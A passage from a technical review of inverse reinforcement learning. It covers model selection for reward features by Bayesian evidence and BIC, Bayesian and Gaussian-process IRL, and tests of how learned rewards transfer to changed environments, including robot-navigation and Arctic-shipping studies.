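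If the data determine every weight, A grows in proportion to the number of observations n in every direction, and ½ log |A| grows like (K/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) keeps only the terms that grow:

log P(D | C) ≈ log P(D | ŵ) − (K/2) log n.

BIC subtracts half the log of the sample size from the maximized log-likelihood for each weight. Many papers multiply this score by −2, as *Role of Central Serotonin in Anticipation of Rewarding and Punishing Outcomes* does when it compares models of learning, so the lowest value is best. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts one nat per weight at any sample size, and estimates predictive accuracy instead of evidence.

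An engineer still has to decide whether n counts drives or decisions. With 20 drives of 200 decisions each, the penalty per weight is 1.5 nats if n counts drives and 4.1 nats if it counts decisions. Decisions within a drive are far from independent, so the right penalty is presumably somewhere in between.

### Crowd and corridor again

The example uses 200 trips at site A, where the crowd always stands in the corridor. The choice frequencies in these trips exactly match the person's choice probabilities. Every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

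The Bayes factor can't distinguish a class with length and crowd from one with length and corridor, because crowd and corridor coincide. Both classes have the same likelihoods and priors, so their marginal likelihoods are equal and the Bayes factor is exactly 1, however many trips are observed.

The next comparison is between smaller and larger lists:

| Feature added | Gain in best log-likelihood | Charge by evidence | Charge by BIC |
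|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, to a list with length | 17.9 | 2.3 | 2.65 |
| Corridor, to a list with length and crowd | 0 | 0.1 | 2.65 |

For the first addition, BIC approximates the Bayesian evidence well, and both methods favor keeping the crowd feature by a huge margin. For the second, BIC gives odds of 14 to 1 against the longer list, rising to 100 to 1 at 10,000 trips, but the evidence gives nearly even odds at any sample size.

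The likelihood depends only on the sum of the crowd and corridor weights, about −2, so the extra weight adds no factor of n to |A|, and there is nothing to charge for. What remains is a small effect of the prior on the sum. With one feature, that prior has a variance of 4. With two, it has a variance of 8. With plenty of data, the charge is the log of the ratio of the two prior densities at −2:

½ log 2 − (−2)²/2 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 0.35 − 0.25 ≈ 0.10.

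Even the sign of this number depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a sum of −2 is more probable with two weights than with one, so the evidence favors the longer feature list by about half a nat. Neither result shows whether the person minds corridors.

BIC's error matters because an engineer could mistake it for real evidence against a feature. An engineer who lists corridor first and then tries adding crowd gets odds of 14 to 1 against crowd, the only feature that would keep the robot out of the crowd at site B. One fix is to count the independent directions in which the features vary (two here) instead of the weights (three).

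Evidence does better once the demonstrations include some from site B. In the earlier example with 495 trips from site A and five from site B, it favors the crowd class over the corridor class by 7 to 8 nats, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. Random cross-validation nearly hid the same difference because it averaged the difference over all 500 trips and compared the average with a standard error. Evidence sums the nats across trips, so uninformative trips don't dilute the informative ones.

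### Bayesian IRL without the evidence

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Bayesian version of the problem. They model the expert's choice of action a in state s as

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)),

where Q\* is the total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Combining this with a prior gives a posterior distribution over rewards. The prior can express what the engineer expects: a Laplacian if most states should have negligible rewards, or a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few goal states should stand out.

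Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores the posterior in small random steps. It accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of the posterior at the new and old rewards. The evidence is the same in both, so it cancels, which is convenient because they consider it hard to compute. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out the integral for the evidence and then drops it for the same reason. So Bayesian IRL in its usual form doesn't compare feature lists, even though the evidence needed to compare them is the denominator of Bayes' rule.

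The posterior is still useful for checking features. At site A, with both features listed, the posterior weight on crowds is about −1, give or take 1.4, however many trips there are. From this the engineer can see that it is still unknown whether this person minds crowds, which neither BIC nor the evidence shows. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result for its own method: with more data, the posterior narrows to the set of rewards equivalent to the expert's, and no further.

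Reducing the posterior to one reward loses this information. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the posterior's mean reward has the lowest expected loss. Here the mean is −1 for the crowd and −1 for the corridor, so a robot that optimizes it at site B takes the shorter route, through the crowd. This agrees with the theorem, because the shorter route is the better bet when the robot knows equally little about the two features. But a robot that kept the whole posterior could ask someone first.

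### Gaussian processes that switch features off

The Gaussian-process method of Levine and colleagues goes further and learns how much each feature matters. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, here over nonlinear rewards. It assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and a kernel defines "similar":

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

The relevance weight λⱼ controls how much a difference in feature j affects the reward. If λⱼ is zero, the feature is ignored, and two states that differ only in that feature get the same reward. The training objective is the sum of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and the log-probability of the rewards under the kernel. The second term favors simple kernels.

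Levine and colleagues use the idea of evidence but don't quite calculate it, because they search for the single best combination of rewards and relevance weights instead of averaging over the rewards. As a result, their objective can rise to infinity when all the relevance weights and rewards shrink to zero. They prevent this with an extra prior, and add a penalty that pushes small relevance weights toward zero. True evidence can't rise to infinity here, because it is the probability of a set of discrete choices, which never exceeds one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) stays closer to the definition of evidence by choosing the kernel with a Laplace approximation that integrates over the rewards.

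Levine and colleagues tested their method on a 32×32 grid with colored objects. The reward was positive within both three cells of one color and two cells of another, negative near only the first color, and zero elsewhere. The other colors were distractors. With two colors there were 128 yes-or-no features of the form "closer than d cells to this color", and with 12 colors there were 768. From 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, the method consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, even as they added distractors.

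The highway experiment is more informative about features. The simulated driver goes as fast as possible but slows down near police cars. The Gaussian process with yes-or-no features was only modestly better than FIRL and linear maximum-entropy IRL on the training highway, but much better on four new random highways. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features. Results with human demonstrations were similar.

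They also say that they picked tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and that a linear method should do about as well when someone already knows the right features. The new highways had the same kinds of vehicles in new random positions. None of these tests included a pair of features that coincided throughout training but differed afterward.

### Letting the number of features vary

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on the feature list itself. Like FIRL, their method combines simple yes-or-no features into composite ones with "and" and "not". But several composite features can apply to the same state, whereas FIRL allows only one per state. The prior on how to combine them is the Indian buffet process, named after customers choosing dishes. Each simple feature is a customer and each composite feature is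 a dish:

1. The first simple feature joins a random number of composite features, α on average.
2. The m-th simple feature joins an existing composite feature with a probability equal to the number of simple features already in it, divided by m.
3. It also starts some new composite features of its own, α/m on average.

The prior therefore allows any number of composite features but expects few. A second prior makes it likely that most simple features go unused.

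The algorithm then samples feature lists and weights together. When it proposes a new composite feature, it draws the weight at random from the prior and accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how the likelihood changes. Most random weights make the fit worse, so the algorithm rarely accepts a useless feature unless its weight happens to be tiny. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each feature list in proportion to its prior probability times its evidence, so it can compare lists by evidence without computing the integral.

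On the colored-object grid, it described the reward with four composite features, against 21 for FIRL. The first two were exactly the conditions in the true reward:

| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near color 1 and near color 2 | 8.61 |
| Near color 1, not near color 2 | −11.53 |
| Near color 1, not near color 2, within 9 cells of color 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within 9 cells of color 3 | 0.51 |

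Color 3 has no effect on the true reward, so the last two lines are unnecessary. Yet the third line raises the penalty by more than half whenever an object of color 3 is around. The list comes from the single most probable sample, and averaging over samples might show how uncertain the third line is. The learned policies performed better than FIRL's. They matched the Gaussian process's policies and beat them when the demonstrations contained random mistakes, but the Gaussian process did slightly better on the highway task.

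Choi and Kim also used 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments, with five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, all simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, all simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

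The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model of how drivers choose. Composite features add 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points, a modest gain given standard errors of up to 0.9 points on the individual figures. The final list has nine features and is easy to read. Hard left turns have the largest penalty, and highways are penalized more than primary streets, which Choi and Kim attribute to short trips, averaging 2.27 miles. The penalty may also partly reflect distance if highway segments tend to be longer, because the simple features they name cover road type, speed limit, lanes, one-way streets and turns, but not segment length.

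### The price of an integral

Each new set of weights requires solving another planning problem, so trying 20 values for each of five weights would mean solving 3.2 million problems for a single feature list. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim's method, which looks only for the most probable reward, handled problems with 576 and 1,024 weights, but they report no results for PolicyWalk on either.

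In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues reduce the computation by fitting a smooth surface to the likelihoods computed so far and using it to choose which reward to try next. They first map equivalent rewards to the same point, so that the search doesn't repeat the planning for rewards that must have the same likelihood. Their goal was to find good rewards, but a surface like this could in principle also be used to estimate the integral. Mandyam and colleagues avoid planning during the search by comparing the expert with simulated agents whose rewards they know, though those agents have to be trained first.

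The other drawback is that the result can depend on the prior. With 200 trips at site A, the prior hardly matters, because the evidence favors the crowd feature by more than 13 nats under any sensible choice. With 20 trips, the prior decides the result. If the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 2, the evidence favors adding the crowd feature to a length-only list by about 2 to 1. If the standard deviation is 20, the evidence is about 2.5 to 1 against adding it. The fitted weights are nearly the same in both cases, but an engineer who picks a very wide prior to be neutral biases the comparison against every extra feature.

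Choi and Kim's 2011 experiments show how much the learned rewards can depend on the prior. On a grid with 36 weights, the error in the learned weights was 4.45 with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the normal prior that had generated the true rewards. Nobody has that prior in a real application, so it makes sense to repeat any comparison with the prior half as wide and twice as wide, and to trust only conclusions that hold at both widths.

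### Who has compared features this way?

Published IRL studies of robots or cars that choose among feature lists by evidence, BIC or AIC are hard to find. The most similar work comes from control theory. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) choose the reward class that minimizes an estimation error plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. The method needs no prior over the weights, but so far they have tested it only in simulation.

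Studies of animals use similar scores to decide how many reward functions an animal switches between, rather than how many features to keep. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow model mice in a labyrinth using a few reward maps, such as one for water and one for home, whose weights drift over time. They chose the number of maps by held-out likelihood. In a simulation with two true maps, two and three scored equally well, so a penalty for the extra map would have favored two. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) reports both BIC and held-out likelihood for different numbers of reward functions.

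Route choice would be an easy place to start. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains how transport researchers' route models correspond to IRL. On a road network, the likelihood has no sampling error, so BIC requires no computation beyond the fit.

The best example comes from a study of human movement. *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination* (O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen, 2009) examined what people minimize when they share a task between two fingers. Fifteen people pressed on two sensors, one with each hand, to produce a total force of 4 to 16 newtons. The three candidate cost terms were the variability of the total force, the sum of squared forces, and the same sum relative to each finger's strength. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared every subset of these terms. The full set beat its closest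 competitor, which lacked variability, by a Bayes factor they describe as strong evidence, although variability made up only about 13% of the cost. AIC and cross-validation also favored the full set.

O'Sullivan and colleagues average the likelihood over samples from the posterior, which penalizes an extra weight less than averaging over the prior would. But the design of the experiment probably matters more than the formula. In ordinary arm movements, larger muscle commands are also noisier, so minimizing effort and minimizing variability predict almost the same movement. Before comparing the models, they found a task in which the predictions differ because some fingers are weak but steady.

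### When every class is wrong

The result can also depend on which part of the behavior the engineer scores. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* compares a cost based on the hand's motion with a composite cost that has two more parameters. The two had nearly equal AIC values, 27.0 and 26.6, when scored on a measure of the hand's path, so the extra parameters looked unnecessary. On a measure of the joint torques, the values were 6.7 and −15.2, which clearly favors the composite cost.

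A larger problem is that the Bayes factor only compares the candidate classes with each other. If none contains the true reward, or the model of how people choose is wrong, the evidence favors whichever class predicts best. In the signpost example, where the person overlooks half of the unmarked detours, adding the signpost feature raises the log-likelihood by 0.039 nats per choice, or 7.8 nats over 200 choices. After subtracting BIC's penalty of 2.65 nats, the odds are well over 100 to 1 in favor of a feature the person doesn't care about, and they grow as more choices are observed.

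There are many ways to make this kind of mistake in route models. Overlapping routes are correlated, so *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* recommends that researchers state whether the correlation enters through the reward, the scale of randomness, groups of travelers or something else, and test that choice. Otherwise, a road feature may win a comparison only because it compensates for the correlation.

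*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* proposes refining models of movement through a series of comparisons by BIC, AIC or Bayes factors. It acknowledges that researchers would describe behavior ever more precisely but give up the search for the true cost. That is acceptable for predicting where a pedestrian will step next, but not for inferring a reward that a robot will optimize in a station nobody has recorded.

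## What does policy performance in a changed environment show, and do the tests agree?

Held-out likelihood, feature matching and Bayesian evidence all compare a fitted model with recorded behavior. A transfer test looks at what a robot does when it optimizes the learned reward somewhere new:

1. Learn the reward in the training environment, then freeze it.
2. Change the environment, for example by moving the walls, the goal or the crowd.
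3. Train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward.
4. Score that policy by some standard other than the learned reward.
5. Compare the score with those of a random policy and the old policy without retraining. If someone knows the true reward, also train a policy on it in the new environment and include its score.

In the station example, a robot with the corridor reward always takes the short route at site B, for a true reward of −2 per trip. The detour gives −1, and choosing between the two routes at random gives −1.5 on average, so the robot does worse than it would by choosing at random.

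Skipping step 3 and scoring the policy that trained alongside the reward can mislead, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows. McKinney and colleagues learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, from preferences between pairs of short clips. Giving the policy that produced the clips more training improved that policy, but made new policies trained on the finished reward worse. They suspect that a well-trained runner produces mostly good clips, which provide little information about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

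### Ways to score the new policy

In a simulation, the researcher usually wrote the true reward, so they can score a policy by adding up the reward it receives. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with two common test cases, a four-legged robot that loses the use of its front legs and a maze whose central wall moves. The score is exact, but it is available only for tasks whose reward someone could write down, and those tasks need IRL least.

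Task success is easier to measure on a real robot, but it doesn't capture how the robot succeeds. The delivery robot can reach its destination even if it walks through the crowd. Fresh demonstrations in the new environment can reveal such differences, as in the feature-matching test, but collecting them takes people's time, and any mistakes people make become part of the standard.

Researchers sometimes use a weaker test. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains policies on simpler tasks, but on two harder ones it checks only whether the learned reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This check doesn't optimize a policy against the reward, which is the step that made Tien and colleagues' robot arm spin.

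### Was it the reward, the training or the score?

When a new policy does badly, a useful check is to compare how much it earns under the learned reward with how much a policy known to behave well earns. If the bad policy earns more, training worked and the reward is wrong. If it earns less, training failed to find behavior that earns more under that reward. At site B, the short route earns more under the corridor reward, so more training would not help.

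In a small environment, an engineer can compute the best policy exactly, which rules out a training failure. McKinney and colleagues did this in a grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inside room. When the reward was a single neural network, some new policies did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse. The network had assigned high rewards to places outside that room that the original policy rarely visited. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

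Training a policy on the true reward shows whether the training algorithm can solve the new environment. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) includes this comparison, and policies learned faster with its learned reward than with the true reward. A learned reward can speed up training by giving more guidance at intermediate steps, so fast learning doesn't prove that it ranks behaviors correctly.

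*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes limited transfer to the variance of the reinforcement learning inside AIRL rather than to AIRL itself. The argument is about environments whose number of states tends to infinity, so it doesn't establish the cause of a particular failure, but it is a good reason to repeat step 3 with several random seeds.

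A policy can also score badly because the measure is flawed. If it earns a high true reward but rarely completes the task, or the reverse, someone should watch it run before blaming the feature list.

### A reward that only helps near the demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found a failure that involves both the reward and the training. They gave several IRL methods four demonstrations of a point moving to the center of a plane. Together, the four paths form an X. The maximum-entropy methods they tested, which used neural networks as rewards, learned high rewards along the X and low ones elsewhere. New policies then had to start between the arms of the X, where the reward gave them almost no guidance.

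With AIRL's reward, the average squared distance from the goal rose from 0.08 at the old starting points to 0.53 at the new ones, although the results varied a lot between three runs. With three times as much training, the distance fell back to 0.08. The reward was highest almost exactly at the goal, so a perfect planner would have performed well with it, but it was still a poor reward for a robot with limited training.

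BC-IRL, their own method, learns the reward differently:

1. Train the policy a little on the current reward.
2. Measure how far its actions are from the demonstrator's.
3. Calculate how a change in the reward would have changed that error, by differentiating through the policy's training step.
4. Adjust the reward to reduce the error.

The policy explores while it trains, so the reward also has to be useful in states outside the demonstrations. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a smooth, bowl-shaped reward around the goal.

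Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. All the training goals lay in a cube with 0.2 m sides. The table shows how often the arm succeeded when the goals came from larger cubes.

| Side of cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old AIRL policy | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
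| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 100% of the time on the training goals, and those trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time, so testing only on those goals would have suggested that the two rewards were about equally good. In the largest cube, retraining on AIRL's reward was no better than keeping the old policy.

Szot and colleagues deliberately used no hand-designed features. A linear reward whose only feature is distance to the goal can't form an X, because it changes at the same rate in every direction. Their results are therefore evidence against using maximum entropy to fit a flexible reward to a few demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about the same method with a short feature list.

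### Which changes are informative?

A wrong reward can pass a transfer test by luck. In a grid world from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, adding a second goal distorted the learned reward, but the policy trained on it still did well. Other changes would have reduced the policy's true reward to zero. FIRL's good results on a new but similar stretch of highway are also weak evidence that its learned reward is correct.

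Changing the transition dynamics (how actions lead to new states) is often more revealing. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, tests this in random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on it was optimal under the changed dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned how good each action had been under the old dynamics, and the new policy barely beat random behavior. An engineer who includes features of actions should therefore test them under new dynamics.

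Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action can be even more ambiguous. Suppose a door is open half the time. A reward of +10 for finding it open and −10 for finding it shut averages to zero, so the demonstrations can't reveal it. In a building where the door is always open, a robot with this reward would keep going back to it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that when the data can't rule out such rewards and the transitions change in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. A feature list avoids this problem if it has no feature for the door.

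Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what successful transfer means. In an environment P, let

loss(P) = true value of the best policy − true value of the policy trained on the learned reward.

A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if the loss is at most ε in every one of them.

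Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that learning from two different environments may not be enough. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states. Actions have no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other. Knowing both experts' policies perfectly would determine the reward up to a constant. But both experts are also almost optimal under the opposite reward, so a finite data set may not rule it out. In a third environment, where rewards can add up to at most 10, a policy trained on the opposite reward has a loss of about 4.8, counting the entropy bonus. They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward directions that each environment leaves undetermined.

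### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Villin and colleagues use these ideas to choose the environment in which the expert should demonstrate next, aiming to minimize the largest loss across the available environments. For each environment P, they compute an information matrix H(P), the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights. If the environment has no randomness, H(P) is proportional to the covariance of the features under the model. Demonstrations in P provide no information about the reward weights along a direction v if v · H(P)v is zero. They call the remaining directions the identifiable subspace of P.

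The method has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Collect demonstrations from every environment in turn until the estimated weights are fairly reliable.
2. **Active phase.** Add up the information matrices of all demonstrations so far to get H(total). For each environment, calculate

gain(P) = maximum over v of [v · H(P)v] / [v · H(total)v],

ask for a demonstration where the gain is largest, refit the weights, and repeat.

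The gain is large when P is informative about something the data so far have barely covered. After the warm-up, the loss in P is at most P's gain times a factor that is the same for every environment.

In the two-station example, with length, crowd and corridor as features, site A determines two directions and site B adds the third. Each site's gain is one divided by the number of trips already recorded there. After 100 trips at site A and one at site B, the gains are 0.01 and 1, so the next trip should be at B. If nine of ten sites look like A and one looks like B, visiting the sites in turn puts 10 of 100 trips at B, while choosing by gain puts about 50 there.

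Villin and colleagues tested their method on sets of 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes by gain needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. This version skipped the warm-up that the theoretical guarantee requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells were worth the same.

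They also learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in sets of ten random environments and tested them in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the even sets, all the environments differ from each other to a similar degree, while in the uneven sets some are near-duplicates and others are very different.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Even sets | Uneven sets |
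|---|---|---|
| Chosen by gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Chosen by gain, with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, behavior cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |

IRL did worse than copying the expert's actions when the demonstrations came from one environment. The usual argument for IRL is that rewards transfer better than policies, but here they did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

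More demonstrations cannot remove the error in directions that none of the available environments determines, so the engineer has to pick a reward by some other rule. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the centroid of a bounded set of compatible rewards. If that set is symmetric between crowd and corridor, its centroid is the even split that fails at site B.

Villin and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They guarantee this in their experiments by giving every state and action its own feature. An extension allows for experts who are slightly mistaken or more random than assumed, but a nearby reward in the same class must still explain their behavior.

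The engineer who can't include the crowd as a feature violates this assumption. With only length and corridor as features, the best fit to equal numbers of trips from A and B has weights of +0.09 per 10 m and +0.51 for the corridor, as if the person liked longer routes and the corridor. These weights are useless, but the fit is also worse, at −0.66 nats per choice compared with −0.58 for the same features at site A alone. Adding a different environment can therefore expose a missing feature, even if it can't supply that feature.

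### Using data from the new environment

Sometimes the engineer already has data showing how the robot's new environment responds to actions, but no expert behavior from that environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Errors in the new policy's estimated values then come from errors in the estimated dynamics of the old and new environments, and from imperfect fitting of the reward. Fitting the reward and the new values together, instead of one after the other, removes the main effect of imperfect fitting.

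The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, with 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary ones from the new. At the lowest of three randomness settings, joint fitting cut the mean squared error in the estimated values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had more than three times the reward error of the separate method (18.6 against 5.6), yet its policy loss was also 0.168. Measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy and measuring its loss.

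Hao and colleagues avoid the usual ambiguity by fixing in advance the reward for giving no treatment. Demonstrations from one environment can't confirm that choice, and a wrong choice could affect the policy in the new environment.

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) change the dynamics and the goal at the same time. The training data includes each dynamics setting and each goal, but never the combination used for the test. Their method learns one representation for the dynamics and another for the goal, then combines them into a reward. On four simulated robots, it reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return.

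But those results relied on some expert data from the test environment, 20% of the states in one trajectory. On HalfCheetah, the return depended heavily on how much of this data the method received:

| Share of expert states | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return relative to expert | 95% | 53% | 27% | 4% |

All three competing methods also failed without these states. ConTraIRL trains policies in the test environment while it is still learning the reward, so these figures don't show how well a frozen reward would work there.

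In simulations of a robot that feeds people, gives them drinks or scratches an itch, ConTraIRL's lead over the best competitor was much larger in success rate than in return. ConTraIRL had a success rate of 62% and reached 70% of the expert's return, compared with 31% and 61% for the competitor.

Another obstacle is that a changed environment may take the robot to states the demonstrator never visited. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools demonstrations from agents with different rewards in the same environment, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others visit the ones it misses. This works if a small set of shared components can describe all the rewards, which is much like assuming a common feature list with different weights for each agent.

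### Ships in the Arctic

The tests disagree in the study with the broadest comparison. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used position broadcasts from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic over nine summer seasons. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighboring one.

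All the rewards used the same 20 features: five for wind, waves, ice and temperature, six for the ship's position and the direction and distance of its goal, and nine for the vessel itself. The main comparison had three rewards:

- **Linear:** a weighted sum of the features, fitted by maximum-entropy IRL.
- **Nonlinear:** a neural network trained by a version of AIRL.
- **Vessel-specific:** the same kind of network with eight extra numbers for each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages.

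The test set had 41 ships that were not in the training data. For the transfer score, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward, trained a new policy on it, and counted how often that policy reached the goal within 512 steps on held-out voyages.

| Reward | Nats per decision | New policy reaches goal |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear | −1.76 | 18% |
| Nonlinear | −1.49 | 59% |
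| Vessel-specific | −1.62 | 59% |
| AIRL as first published | −1.43 | 81% |
| Vessel-specific, original code | −1.29 | 35% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 62% |

Replacing the linear reward with the nonlinear one raised the typical probability of a recorded move by 30.3%, or by 50.9% when ships rather than moves are weighted equally. Much of the 50.9% gain came from avoiding very bad predictions. For the ship that the linear reward predicted worst, the log-likelihood rose from −5.04 to −1.51 nats per decision. Adding vessel-specific numbers then lowered the likelihood by 16.5%, also with ships weighted equally. Errors in matching feature expectations on the test ships ranked the rewards in the same order, with 617 for the nonlinear reward, 677 for the vessel-specific one and 826 for the linear one.

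Complete routes gave nearly the opposite result. The linear reward's routes were the most realistic, with a Hausdorff distance of 45.6 km from the real ones (the largest distance from any point on one route to the nearest point on the other). They followed the right channels and were 0.77 times as long as the real routes, but stopped short of the goal. Routes from the nonlinear and vessel-specific rewards were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones.

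The transfer test ranked the rewards differently. New policies trained on the nonlinear and vessel-specific rewards did equally well. On the linear reward, the success rate rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%, as the policy learned to linger in high-reward waters instead of reaching its destination. The original vessel-specific code had the best likelihood but transferred unreliably, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three runs. Its training includes a term for copying the expert's actions directly, which helps prediction but doesn't necessarily improve the reward.

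The policy trained alongside the vessel-specific reward reached the goal only 4% of the time, while new policies trained on the same reward reached it 59% of the time. McKinney and colleagues found the opposite, with new policies doing worse than the original. The original policy's performance can therefore understate or overstate the quality of the reward.

### Hiding the vessel features

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues suspected that the vessel-specific numbers might help if the reward had no other information about the ship. They registered this hypothesis in advance, then removed all nine vessel features. The table's values are in nats per decision.

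| Reward | All 20 features | 11 features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | −1.90 |
| Nonlinear | −1.49 | −1.45 |
| Vessel-specific | −1.62 | −1.57 |

The hypothesis was wrong. The vessel-specific reward still did worse than the nonlinear reward, which did slightly better without the vessel features. The ships differed mainly in speed, which the model doesn't include, and that difference largely disappeared among ships on the same route.

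Real ships may still have hidden preferences that the vessel-specific method missed. In one simulation, two groups of artificial ships favored different compass directions. Knowing each ship's group could have improved predictions by 0.133 nats per decision, but the method failed to tell the groups apart.

Without the vessel features, the linear reward fell to the level of random moves, even though Vaidheeswaran and colleagues offer a proof that these features can't affect its policy. A vessel's size is the same throughout a voyage, so it adds the same constant to the reward at every step. But their model ends a voyage on arrival and gives the goal a value of zero, so a route with 100 moves includes the constant 100 times and a route with 80 moves includes it 80 times. The constant therefore affects longer routes more and can change which route the policy takes. The proof seems to overlook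 this, and the drop in likelihood is what one would expect if the constant did affect the route.

### Was it the size of the class or the algorithm?

The larger reward class can't by itself explain the overlong routes. A neural network over the same 20 features can closely approximate any weighted sum of them, including the linear reward that produced the realistic routes. The nonlinear class therefore contained a reward that produces realistic routes, but training converged on a different one.

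The comparison also changes both the form of the reward and the training method. The linear reward is fitted by a likelihood method that plans over the whole graph, while the nonlinear reward, a neural network, is trained adversarially with sampled voyages. A cleaner test would fit the neural network by the same likelihood method, or train the linear reward adversarially.

With the same features, success after retraining ranged from 35% to 81% across the different networks, which suggests that the algorithm matters a lot. The original version of AIRL did best. It transfers a reward that depends only on the state, without the shaping term, while the study's main version also lets the reward depend on the action. So a smaller class of neural networks transferred better than a larger one, as in the 2017 experiment, although the training also differed.

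A simpler explanation for the linear reward's poor transfer may be that it lacks a constant feature. Without one, it can't subtract the same amount for every move a ship makes, whereas a neural network normally includes a constant term. If waters near the goal have a positive reward and there is no such penalty, a ship gains by waiting there forever. Adding a constant feature and repeating the test would show how much of the gap between 18% and 59% is due to its absence.

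The transfer score is also lenient. The test voyages averaged about 85 moves, but a ship could take six times as many and still count as a success. A reward that ignored ice and only counted arrival could score 100%. The ships and voyages were new, but the map and the effects of each move were the same as in training. The scores therefore show which rewards can train a new policy to reach a port, but not which reward best captures how captains deal with ice.
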